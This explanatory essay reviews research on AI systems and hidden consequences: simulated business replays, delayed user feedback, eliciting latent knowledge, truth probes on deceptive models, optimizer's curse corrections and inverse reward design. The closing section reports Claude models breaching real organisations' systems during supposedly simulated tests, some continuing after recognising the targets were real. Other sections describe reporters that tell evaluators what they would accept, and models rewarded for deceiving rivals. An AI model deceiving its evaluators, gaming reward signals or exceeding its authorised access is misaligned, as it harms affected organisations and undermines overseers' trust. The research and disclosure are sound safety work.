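Developers can write the rules of a small simulated world in code instead of relying on a language model's forecasts. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) does this with SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. An AI agent does the buying for 90 days. When stock runs out, the wholesaler loses sales that never appear in its records, and in some tests restaurants that receive too little gradually order less. The agent can keep restaurants supplied with emergency purchases, but these cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price and drain its cash.

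The simulator can restore its exact state from any morning and let the agent continue from there several times. Each continuation has the same past and faces the same random events, so differences in profit come from the agent's decisions. The table shows four continuations from day 60 of a quarter in which a supplier had become unreliable.

| Continuation | Ordered on days 60–62 | Short deliveries, days 60–89 | Emergency purchases | Quarter's profit |
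|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 |
| Second | 956 kg | 30 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 |
| Third, which withdrew protection from customers | 667 kg | 110 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 |
| Fourth, which ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 |

In the original run, the business lost $3,632. All four continuations also lost money, but the first two lost less than the original. The training method scores a continuation 1 if it does better than the original run and 0 if it doesn't, then makes the successful decisions more likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from them.

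Replay can also estimate the value of an action that the AI system didn't take. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol often wrote that they should restock after a shortage but then didn't, raising their orders in only eight of the 50 cases that Bansal and colleagues examined. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the intended orders, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

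Agents that identified a delayed consequence often failed to act on it. Of 323 quarters in which short deliveries could drive customers away, agents connected falling orders with their own earlier shortfalls in 69. In only 12 of those 69 did they also protect all their restaurant and catering customers within three days. Across 859 runs of 16 models, three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, at $7,749.

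Bansal and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on continuations from four simulated businesses, then tested it on one it had never seen. With the same instructions, it lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 could easily be chance, as its standard error is $1,133. The model's behaviour changed more clearly. It withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. The rate at which it recognised in writing how stockouts distort the sales records stayed at about 85%. It also kept too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, while Astra spent $4,190.

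In an earlier attempt, the researchers rewarded good restocking decisions for one product at a time. Daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell because the reward omitted the effects of products sharing delivery fees and cash, and of unsold stock aging from one day to the next. A reward based on the whole quarter includes those effects.

The replay calculates exact outcomes, but only in a simulation whose rules the researchers wrote. They fitted parts of it to public data and consulted real wholesalers, but the unfamiliar business followed the same rules as the others, and no agent bought anything for a real company. Harm to customers counted only if it reduced profit.

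### Asking the same people again

Real consequences occur whether or not anyone thought to simulate them. An earlier version of *RLHS* made its theoretical case for simply delaying human feedback. Simulating the consequences instead avoids the wait and the risk to real people. That risk matters because people act on what an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

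*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed feedback with a browser extension called BITE. BITE asks users to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then watches for a later email on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. When one arrives, it shows users the conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

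Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both ratings, usually about two days apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32 and rising in eight. The average change was −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Accuracy ratings changed in 23 cases, falling in 20, but the result was not statistically significant.

These numbers are weak evidence. The researchers tested five qualities, and five independent tests have about a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. More than two-thirds of the recorded use was homework. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the person followed the advice. Being asked twice may also make people more critical, and one participant said the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with her.

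The interviews show more clearly what a delay can add. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Another followed a recipe and needed YouTube to understand it. A simulator would have needed information about the policy's repeal to predict the first complaint.

No one has yet run the test that would settle which method is better. Liang and colleagues show that training on simulated outcomes can produce a more useful assistant, but their experiments used invented shops where a table contained every relevant fact. Gebreegziabher and colleagues show that some real users change their minds, but they did not train a model on the later ratings. Follow-up is also hard to do on a large scale. Denton and colleagues add that its results are difficult to attribute to a model's behaviour, because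 so much else happens in people's lives, and usually arrive too late to influence the model's training.

Developers could combine the two methods by simulating outcomes for most conversations, following up a random sample of real ones, and looking for complaints that the simulator didn't predict. If a few customers reported broken dishwashers, developers would learn that the simulator needed to look more than a month ahead. But people can report only the harms they notice, however late developers follow up. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that long use of a chatbot can lead people to see their own personality as more like the chatbot's without realising it.

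## Can an AI be trained to report what it knows and its evaluators cannot see?

Developers can sometimes learn about a hidden consequence from the AI system itself, without a simulation or a follow-up survey, because the system may already have the information. The assistant that broke into a restaurant's booking system has a record of everything it did there. If developers could train it to answer questions about that record honestly, the diner could rate the outcome knowing how she got her table. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the general problem, which they call ELK, of training a model to report what it has worked out about facts that its questioners cannot observe.

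### The diamond and its cameras

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through cameras, but the vault's locks, doors and other devices work together in ways too complicated for her to follow, so an AI operates them. Part of this AI, the *predictor*, uses recent footage to predict what the cameras would record if the AI took a proposed sequence of actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video the model rates highest.

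A thorough search might find a sequence of actions in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera showing it still in place. The plan would get a top rating because the video looks perfect. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might defeat those too, and the owner would have to keep buying sensors to guard against the security system's own plans.

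The predictor must have represented the screen somehow, because it predicted that the video would still show the diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is "no", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

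Training the reporter requires correct answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. For example, developers could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. They would train the reporter on those cases and hope that it still answers correctly in harder ones.

### Two reporters with the same score

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One finds where the predictor represents the diamond and translates that into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, this reporter looks up the points that contain the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "out of the country". The other works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues call this second kind a *human simulator*, and Friedl and colleagues call it an *evaluation simulator*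 because the evaluator doesn't have to be human.

| What happens | What the evaluator concludes | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief gives up | The diamond is safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief takes the diamond and leaves a screen | The diamond is safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

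Both reporters will get full marks on cases like the first two, however many of them the developers include in training. Cases like the third would separate the reporters, but the evaluator would label them wrongly. As with the peach that someone labelled an apricot, a reporter that copies the labeller's mistakes scores higher. If the evaluator makes five predictable mistakes in 10,000 questions, the simulator scores 10,000 and the honest reporter scores 9,995.

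Christiano and colleagues look for data that would favour the honest reporter. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the operator can think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software and exploits one that the watcher doesn't check for. A reporter that simulates the watcher will then give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more careful watcher, who checks for all 100, will match the labels. It would fail later, when the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

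Giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding leads to the same difficulty. The reporter could simulate the best-informed person such help could produce, and the predictor might still know something this person doesn't.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any consistent situation where it fails, however unlikely, because they want one that keeps working as systems become more capable. Such a counterexample doesn't show that the method would fail on a real model.

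### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem by representing the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows showing what affects what. Variables with an arrow into a decision are *observable* to the decision-maker, and the rest are *latent*. The reward the developers give can depend only on variables they observe.

In their weather example, the station reports temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. Sunshine affects the other readings, so a system might infer it from them. The developers can ask the system about sunshine, but they can't reward it for answering correctly because they have no sunshine readings to check the answer against.

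An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

where o is what the system observes and P comes from its own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues compare it to a football referee who trusts linesmen that are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but untruthful. A referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is also honest and untruthful.

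Developers can't usually see what a system believes, but they can sometimes check whether its answer is true. If they reward true answers, the system does best by giving the answer it considers most likely, which is the honest one. Under some technical conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a capable enough system whose observations determine the answer (Theorem 4.1). Rewarding true answers would therefore work well if developers always knew which answers were true.

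### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Friedl and colleagues' main results concern evaluators who don't always know the correct answer. In their example, a system judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer also judges each piece, and the system scores 1 if it agrees with her and 0 if it doesn't.

Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes *learnable* mistakes during training. Her mistakes are learnable if, on some question, the system's best guess about her verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. In that case, every system that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

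Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of the code that contains a certain memory fault. A system that recognises the fault earns an average reward of 0.9 by calling such code correct and only 0.1 by calling it faulty. If the evaluator instead gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of all code, the system would earn 0.9 on average by reporting its beliefs and could not do better. Honesty is therefore still the best strategy when the evaluator's errors are random, but it may not be when the system can predict them.

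The theorem applies only to systems that earn the maximum possible reward. Real models usually fall a little short, so a few learnable mistakes in the labels don't necessarily make them dishonest. Christiano and colleagues note that a training method that favoured the honest reporter when labels were perfect would still favour it if errors were rare enough. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and training a critic to point out how a confident person might be wrong.

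Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer is right about every piece of code in the training data but would be wrong about some code outside it. The system's goal could be to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answer to every training question, so a system with either goal can earn full reward. If the training strategy doesn't distinguish between systems that do equally well, it may produce the evaluation simulator, which says what the engineer would say. That system will call faulty code correct when the fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

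### What the impossibility covers

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. This is a weaker claim than their title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests. Theorem 5.2 shows that such training may fail to produce an honest system but gives no probability of failure, so it would hold even if training succeeded 99 times out of 100.

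The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. A training method that can't distinguish between two systems can't guarantee which one it will select. Friedl and colleagues first prove this for any two goals that agree during training and diverge later, and honesty is a special case. The result is still useful because it identifies what a developer who expects honesty has to justify.

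A strategy counts as indifferent here if, for all the developers know, it could produce either system. Real training is biased towards some solutions, perhaps simpler ones. If developers had good evidence that this bias favoured honesty, the theorem would not apply, even if they never looked inside the model. More questions that the evaluator can judge would not provide that evidence.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a preference deliberately, by penalising some feature of the reporter's internal computation:

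- *Penalise complexity.* An evaluation simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while an honest reporter only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor. But if the predictor is large and unfamiliar enough, locating "the diamond" in it could be more complicated than modelling a person.
- *Penalise computation.* An honest reporter can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to work through the human's reasoning. This fails if the human's reasoning is easy to reproduce on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of questions might prevent that.
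- *Penalise reliance on the final video.* An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs, but a simulator seems to need the finished video. Now suppose the thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged it, people will certainly believe that the diamond is safe. A reporter in a hurry could answer "safe" before the predictor has worked out whether he takes it.

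These penalties make the simulator's task harder in some circumstances, but none of them rules it out in the worst case.

The theorems also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that both interpret a question the same way. Friedl and colleagues set aside cases where concepts don't match, such as a learned model with no clear counterpart to "apricot". Such mismatches would probably make the problem harder. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward, which excludes the vault, where the owner acts on the reporter's answers.

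The impossibility result applies to methods that choose between systems by behaviour alone, so it does not cover methods that examine a model's internal states. Such methods could distinguish two systems that give identical answers but compute them differently. Experiments are needed to show whether these methods work.

### The "quirky" models

The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activity that researchers train to predict whether a statement is true. Lang and Forré proposed the same kind of probe for inferring an evaluator's values. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models they had trained to give wrong answers.

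The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question, and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In the arithmetic set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for him 21 + 34 = 65 is true. They then trained probes on questions with Alice's name and tested the probes on questions with Bob's.

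For Alice, "the correct answer" and "what the model will say" are always the same, so the training labels can't determine which of them a probe learns to predict. This is the ambiguity of Theorem 5.2, but here the researchers could check which one the probe learned because they knew the correct answers to Bob's questions.

They scored probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to match Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard questions, so the best method recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. When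 the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89% of the gap.

Models process text in a series of layers, and the results depended on which layer was probed. Probes on the middle layers mostly predicted the correct answer, whatever the model went on to say. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well, on the kind of question it was trained on, as a probe at any layer.

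They also tried methods that find a candidate for truth without labels. One searches for a weighted sum that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to about 1. It rarely followed Bob's mistakes, but it recovered only 54% of the gap in the hardest test. Since it needs no labels, it should be able to learn from all the questions, but when the researchers let it do so, its recovery fell to 15%.

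Internal activity can also be used to raise an alarm without supplying the right answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the report on the diamond, aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to. To test this kind of alarm, Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's pattern was from it. With the best probes, this distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

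The alarm may have responded partly to Bob's name. On three sets of questions, the models answered Bob and Alice in much the same way, so there was little wrongdoing to detect, yet the alarm's scores still ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. Its scores were close to 1 on most of the other sets, which suggests that it also responded to a change in how the models reached their answers.

These models had learned the truth before the researchers trained them to make mistakes, and a name triggered each kind of mistake. The truth might be harder to recover from a system that became an evaluation simulator over a long period of training. Still, the result didn't depend much on the researchers' light retraining method. When they adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, average recovery across methods fell only from 56% to 53%.

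### Later probes, and why some score below chance

Other probes have done well on clear cases. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe on the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B that classified unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception.

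A common objection to truth probes is that they may detect something that only correlates with truth in their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that some truth probes fail on simple negations. Such a probe might, for instance, classify "Paris is not in France" as true because it responds to familiar combinations of words.

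Some recent scores have been worse than guessing. Jayabahu cites one 2026 study in which the average across four models fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that had not targeted the probe, and another that reported 0.374 for models prompted to deceive. These scores do not necessarily mean that the models have learned to hide the truth or have stopped representing it.

Jayabahu shows that a probe can score this badly while the truth is still easy to read. In his game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change every time, so a probe can't succeed by predicting only the letter.

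The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with allies and always opposite in conversations with rivals. If researchers fit a probe only on conversations with allies and it learns the prescribed answer, it will therefore rank the rival cases backwards when used to detect the truth. On those cases, its score for detecting the truth and its score for detecting the prescribed answer must add up to 1, so a truth score of 0.006 means a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

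The table gives truth scores for rival conversations, using probes on each model's last layer.

| Model | Rivals who got a false answer | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on allies and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
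| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded but gave every rival the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

A probe could therefore still find the true bit. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the second kind of probe had both about twice as many examples and correctly labelled conversations with rivals. Jayabahu also doesn't claim to have explained the low scores in other studies.

The result fits well with Mallen and colleagues' findings about layers. In the Gemma, Qwen and first Llama models in the table, the probe fitted on allies also reached 1.000 at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones. Choosing an early layer might have avoided the problem here, but developers can't confirm this by testing on questions they trust. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes that both scored perfectly on conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals,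 one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

His game is also easier than the vault because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may just find a copy of it. When the models had to infer the bit instead, none that he tested deceived rivals reliably, so he couldn't test whether a probe would expose a model that concealed its own conclusion.

Looking inside a model therefore gets around Friedl and colleagues' theorem, but the probe can have the same ambiguity. To reduce that ambiguity, developers need examples where somebody knows the truth and it differs from what the evaluator would accept. They can create some by staging thefts or take them from benchmarks that withhold a sensor from the evaluator. A probe trained on staged thefts could still learn to predict what the people who staged them would notice. For a theft that relies on physics nobody understands, developers would have to trust the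 probe to generalise, and the quirky models are only modest evidence that it would.

### From a reported fact to a value

An honest reporter can reveal that the diamond is gone, and the owner can easily judge how bad that is. In the earlier disk-tidying example, it can reveal that the assistant deleted the user's backups, but the user has to supply the value of −6 herself.

The user also has to ask the right question. For the vault, "Does the video show what is really happening?" would expose many tricks. But the assistant would honestly answer "yes" to the same question about the message "disk space freed", because it did free some space. The user would have to ask specifically about the backups.

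An honest answer in Friedl and colleagues' sense also leaves out how confident the system is. If the diamond is worth 100 to its owner and the system assigns a 40% chance to theft, its honest answer is "safe". The owner would then value the outcome at 100, although its expected value given the system's information is 60. She needs the probability as well as the best guess to estimate the value.

The version of the problem that Christiano and colleagues try to solve covers only concrete questions with unambiguous answers, so it excludes the question of how good the consequences are. To judge the distant future, a person might need facts that a reporter can't explain to her and concepts she doesn't have, such as those for deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally.

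They sketch a way to rely on simpler judgements. The owner uses honest reports to compare possible versions of herself a day from now, and picks the one she would most trust to judge what comes next. She might prefer a version who had eaten to one who had missed a meal. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and the process repeats until some later self understands enough to judge the larger consequences. The AI predicts these choices and acts on them now.

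Each step needs only a judgement about familiar facts, but a series of acceptable steps can still end badly. In Christiano and colleagues' example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer and, five years later, devotes her life to making paperclips. No report about any single day would have alarmed her. They tentatively suggest consulting many possible versions of her who saw different advertisements, since almost none of them would want to make paperclips. Like scoring plans by what people want now, this would discount some well-founded changes of mind, so someone would still have to judge which changes to trust.

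## How much should an uncertain estimate be marked down, and when should a system hold back?

Every estimate of a hidden consequence contains some error, whether the estimate comes from a reward model, a surrogate, a simulation or the AI system's own report. These errors don't cancel out when a system compares many options and takes the one with the highest estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and often both are true.

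### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a correction. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that with 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2.

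Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though by less than the original paper reported. If the three true values are 1 apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The paper reported an average of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler attributed in their 2007 correction to an error in their simulation.

A system that tests one change at a time has the same problem if it keeps only the changes that test well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes an AI system worse by an amount e, and a test whose random error has a standard deviation of e. The change passes as an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the test overstates its value by 1.53e on average. If e is 2 points of accuracy, a change that passes will appear to raise accuracy by about 1 point on average,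 when it actually lowers it by 2.

### Deriving the correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a description of how much options of this kind tend to be worth. Let the true value μ be normally distributed with mean m and variance σ², and let the estimate V be normally distributed around μ with error variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability of μ given V is proportional to

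exp(−(μ − m)² / (2σ²) − (V − μ)² / (2s²))

This is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (μ − m) / σ² = (V − μ) / s², and solving for μ gives

corrected value = m + α(V − m), with α = σ² / (σ² + s²)

The factor α is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that survives. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a noisy one. With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the correction can reverse a ranking:

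| Option | Estimate | Error variance | α | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly observed | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Well observed | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

This correction removes the curse if the prior and the variances are right. The corrected value is then right on average for a given estimate, which the chooser knows, so choosing the highest corrected value adds no bias. An unbiased estimate, by contrast, is right on average for a given true value, which the chooser doesn't know.

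If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, the correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports a similar result for language model leaderboards, where correcting the scores reduces the winner's inflated lead but near-tied models remain hard to rank.

### Where does the prior come from?

The other options can sometimes supply it. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, nine of them with unreliable labels. Each of those nine labels is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The tenth box has an exact label of 50. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes, so α is roughly 5/72, or 0.07.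 The labels average 48.6, so the corrected value of the box marked 60 is 49.4, slightly less than the 50 coins known to be in the tenth. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes.

*SAGE* (2026) applies this method to successive changes in a language model's instructions. The measured gains from these changes combined to 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The measurement noise was larger than the estimated spread of true effects, so α is below one half.

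When a consequence is unlike anything seen before, there are no similar options from which to estimate a prior. Another commenter objects that the correction then replaces one set of doubtful estimates with another. That is fair, but taking an estimate at face value also assumes a prior, one with infinite variance, because α equals 1 only in that case. Even a rough prior is usually more believable than one with infinite variance.

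Another common safeguard is to choose an option with one set of data and estimate its value with another, so that luck in the first set doesn't carry over. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that this doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. In its constructed example, a straight line accurately predicts the outcomes of past treatments, but the treatment with the best forecast is the most extreme one, far from most of the data. Its forecast is at least half of the best possible outcome, while its actual result is zero.

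### When a very high estimate is bad news

The formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed, so huge ones are very rare. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones whose density is proportional to 1 / (1 + x²)². Both have variance 1, and the true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Estimate | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
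|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With normal errors, an estimate of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5. When errors have heavy tails, an ordinary option with a very large error is a far more likely explanation. Someone who applied the normal formula to heavy-tailed errors would expect a value of 5 and get 0.4. Someone who knew the true shape of the errors would correctly pass over the option that scored 10 and choose one that scored about 3.

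Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and only options scoring above some threshold qualify. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the qualifying options falls back to the average of all options (Theorem 5). If the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the average keeps rising (Theorem 6).

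RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model, but that penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this failure. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the trained model can behave like the starting model almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output whose reward is far too high. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero.

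Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and both models were small.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same result, points out that a measure tends to fail in particular kinds of situation. A smile on a human-looking face usually means a happy person, but not in a world with more smiling dummies than people. A system that searches for smiles may select the dummies, however light the tails are in ordinary conditions. A correction based on past errors can't prevent this, because those errors were measured in situations where they were small.

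### A stated goal as evidence

A system can be uncertain about the goal as well as the facts. Several return functions can fit partial feedback equally well, and a designer's written reward may leave the goal just as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence of what its designer wants in the situations she had in mind.

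In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where possible and avoiding grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and if it follows the reward literally, it drives in.

Let w be a list of weights that says how much the true reward depends on each kind of ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice tends to pick a reward that produces good behaviour on her test maps, so that

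P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ counts how often the robot meets each kind of ground when it follows the stated reward on those maps, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other stated rewards would have done there. On a map without lava, the count for lava is zero whatever the robot does, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero throughout and has no effect. If the robot initially gave a 5% chance that lava is disastrous, it still gives 5% after reading Alice's reward. It does learn about grass, because Alice is more likely to write a reward that keeps it off the grass if she dislikes grass being driven on.

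If Alice had tested the robot on a map with lava and still left lava out of the reward, the omission would have been evidence that she didn't mind it. As with the blank log, what the omission means depends on whether she would have mentioned lava if she had minded it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this inference with cautious planning on simulated maps where 5% of the ground was lava. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no built-in category for lava and received only raw sensor readings. The task was much harder for both robots when a classifier first sorted the ground into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The method also needs its set of possible rewards to include one close to the true reward.

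### Three rules for one patch of ground

A robot that knows the weight is uncertain must still decide what to do. Suppose it gains 10 points for reaching the target. The direct route crosses an unfamiliar patch and loses 2 points for time, while a detour on familiar ground loses 5. The patch has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of being lava, in which case crossing it loses another 40 points. The robot can also stop and ask Alice, which loses 1 point.

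| Rule | What the robot does | Value if harmless | Value if lava | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Crosses | 8 | −32 | 6 |
| Best worst case | Takes the detour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask first | Asks, then takes the better route | 7 | 4 | 6.85 |

The expected-value rule replaces the uncertain value of the patch with its average, −2, and then ignores the uncertainty. This works well if the estimated 5% chance of lava is about right. But crossing is better than the detour only if the chance is below 7.5%, and nothing in the test maps could distinguish 5% from 10%.

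The worst-case rule doesn't need the probability, but it loses the robot a point on average here, and the loss can be much larger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids unknown ground, as it would under the minimax method for unseen rewards, also avoids an unexpected pot of gold.

The choice of zero point can also change which action the rule selects. The table measures everything against staying put. If the robot measures against crossing the patch instead, crossing is worth 0. The detour is then 3 worse if the patch is harmless and 37 better if it is lava, so its worst case is −3 and the cautious robot drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several zero points. Measuring against the robot's average behaviour on the training maps worked best, probably because the new maps were similar. Measuring against the starting position makes a robot stay where it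 is when it is very uncertain, which is often what people would want. But almost any route through a real town includes something new, so a robot that assumes the worst about everything new would never set out.

Asking first is the best of the three options here, as long as asking lowers the value by less than 1.85. Even if Alice answers wrongly one time in ten, asking is worth 6.38 on average, which is more than 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential. But the burden grows with the number of questions, and if a robot asks about every new kind of paving, its owner will soon approve its requests without checking them. The robot also has to recognize when it needs to ask.

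### Is any of this real?

An AI agent can also be unsure whether its actions have real effects, because developers test agents in realistic simulations. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had harmed real organisations during tests that were meant to be simulated.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, across three organisations in total. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told in their instructions that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

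| Model | What it believed, according to Anthropic | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It eventually recognised that the system was real. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. | Continued every time |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. | Continued, affecting 15 real systems |
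| Internal research model (one run) | It assumed that the systems were simulated, then concluded from later evidence that its target was real. | Stopped |

Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. It says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but says Mythos 5's conduct fell short whatever the model believed. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it published the statement.

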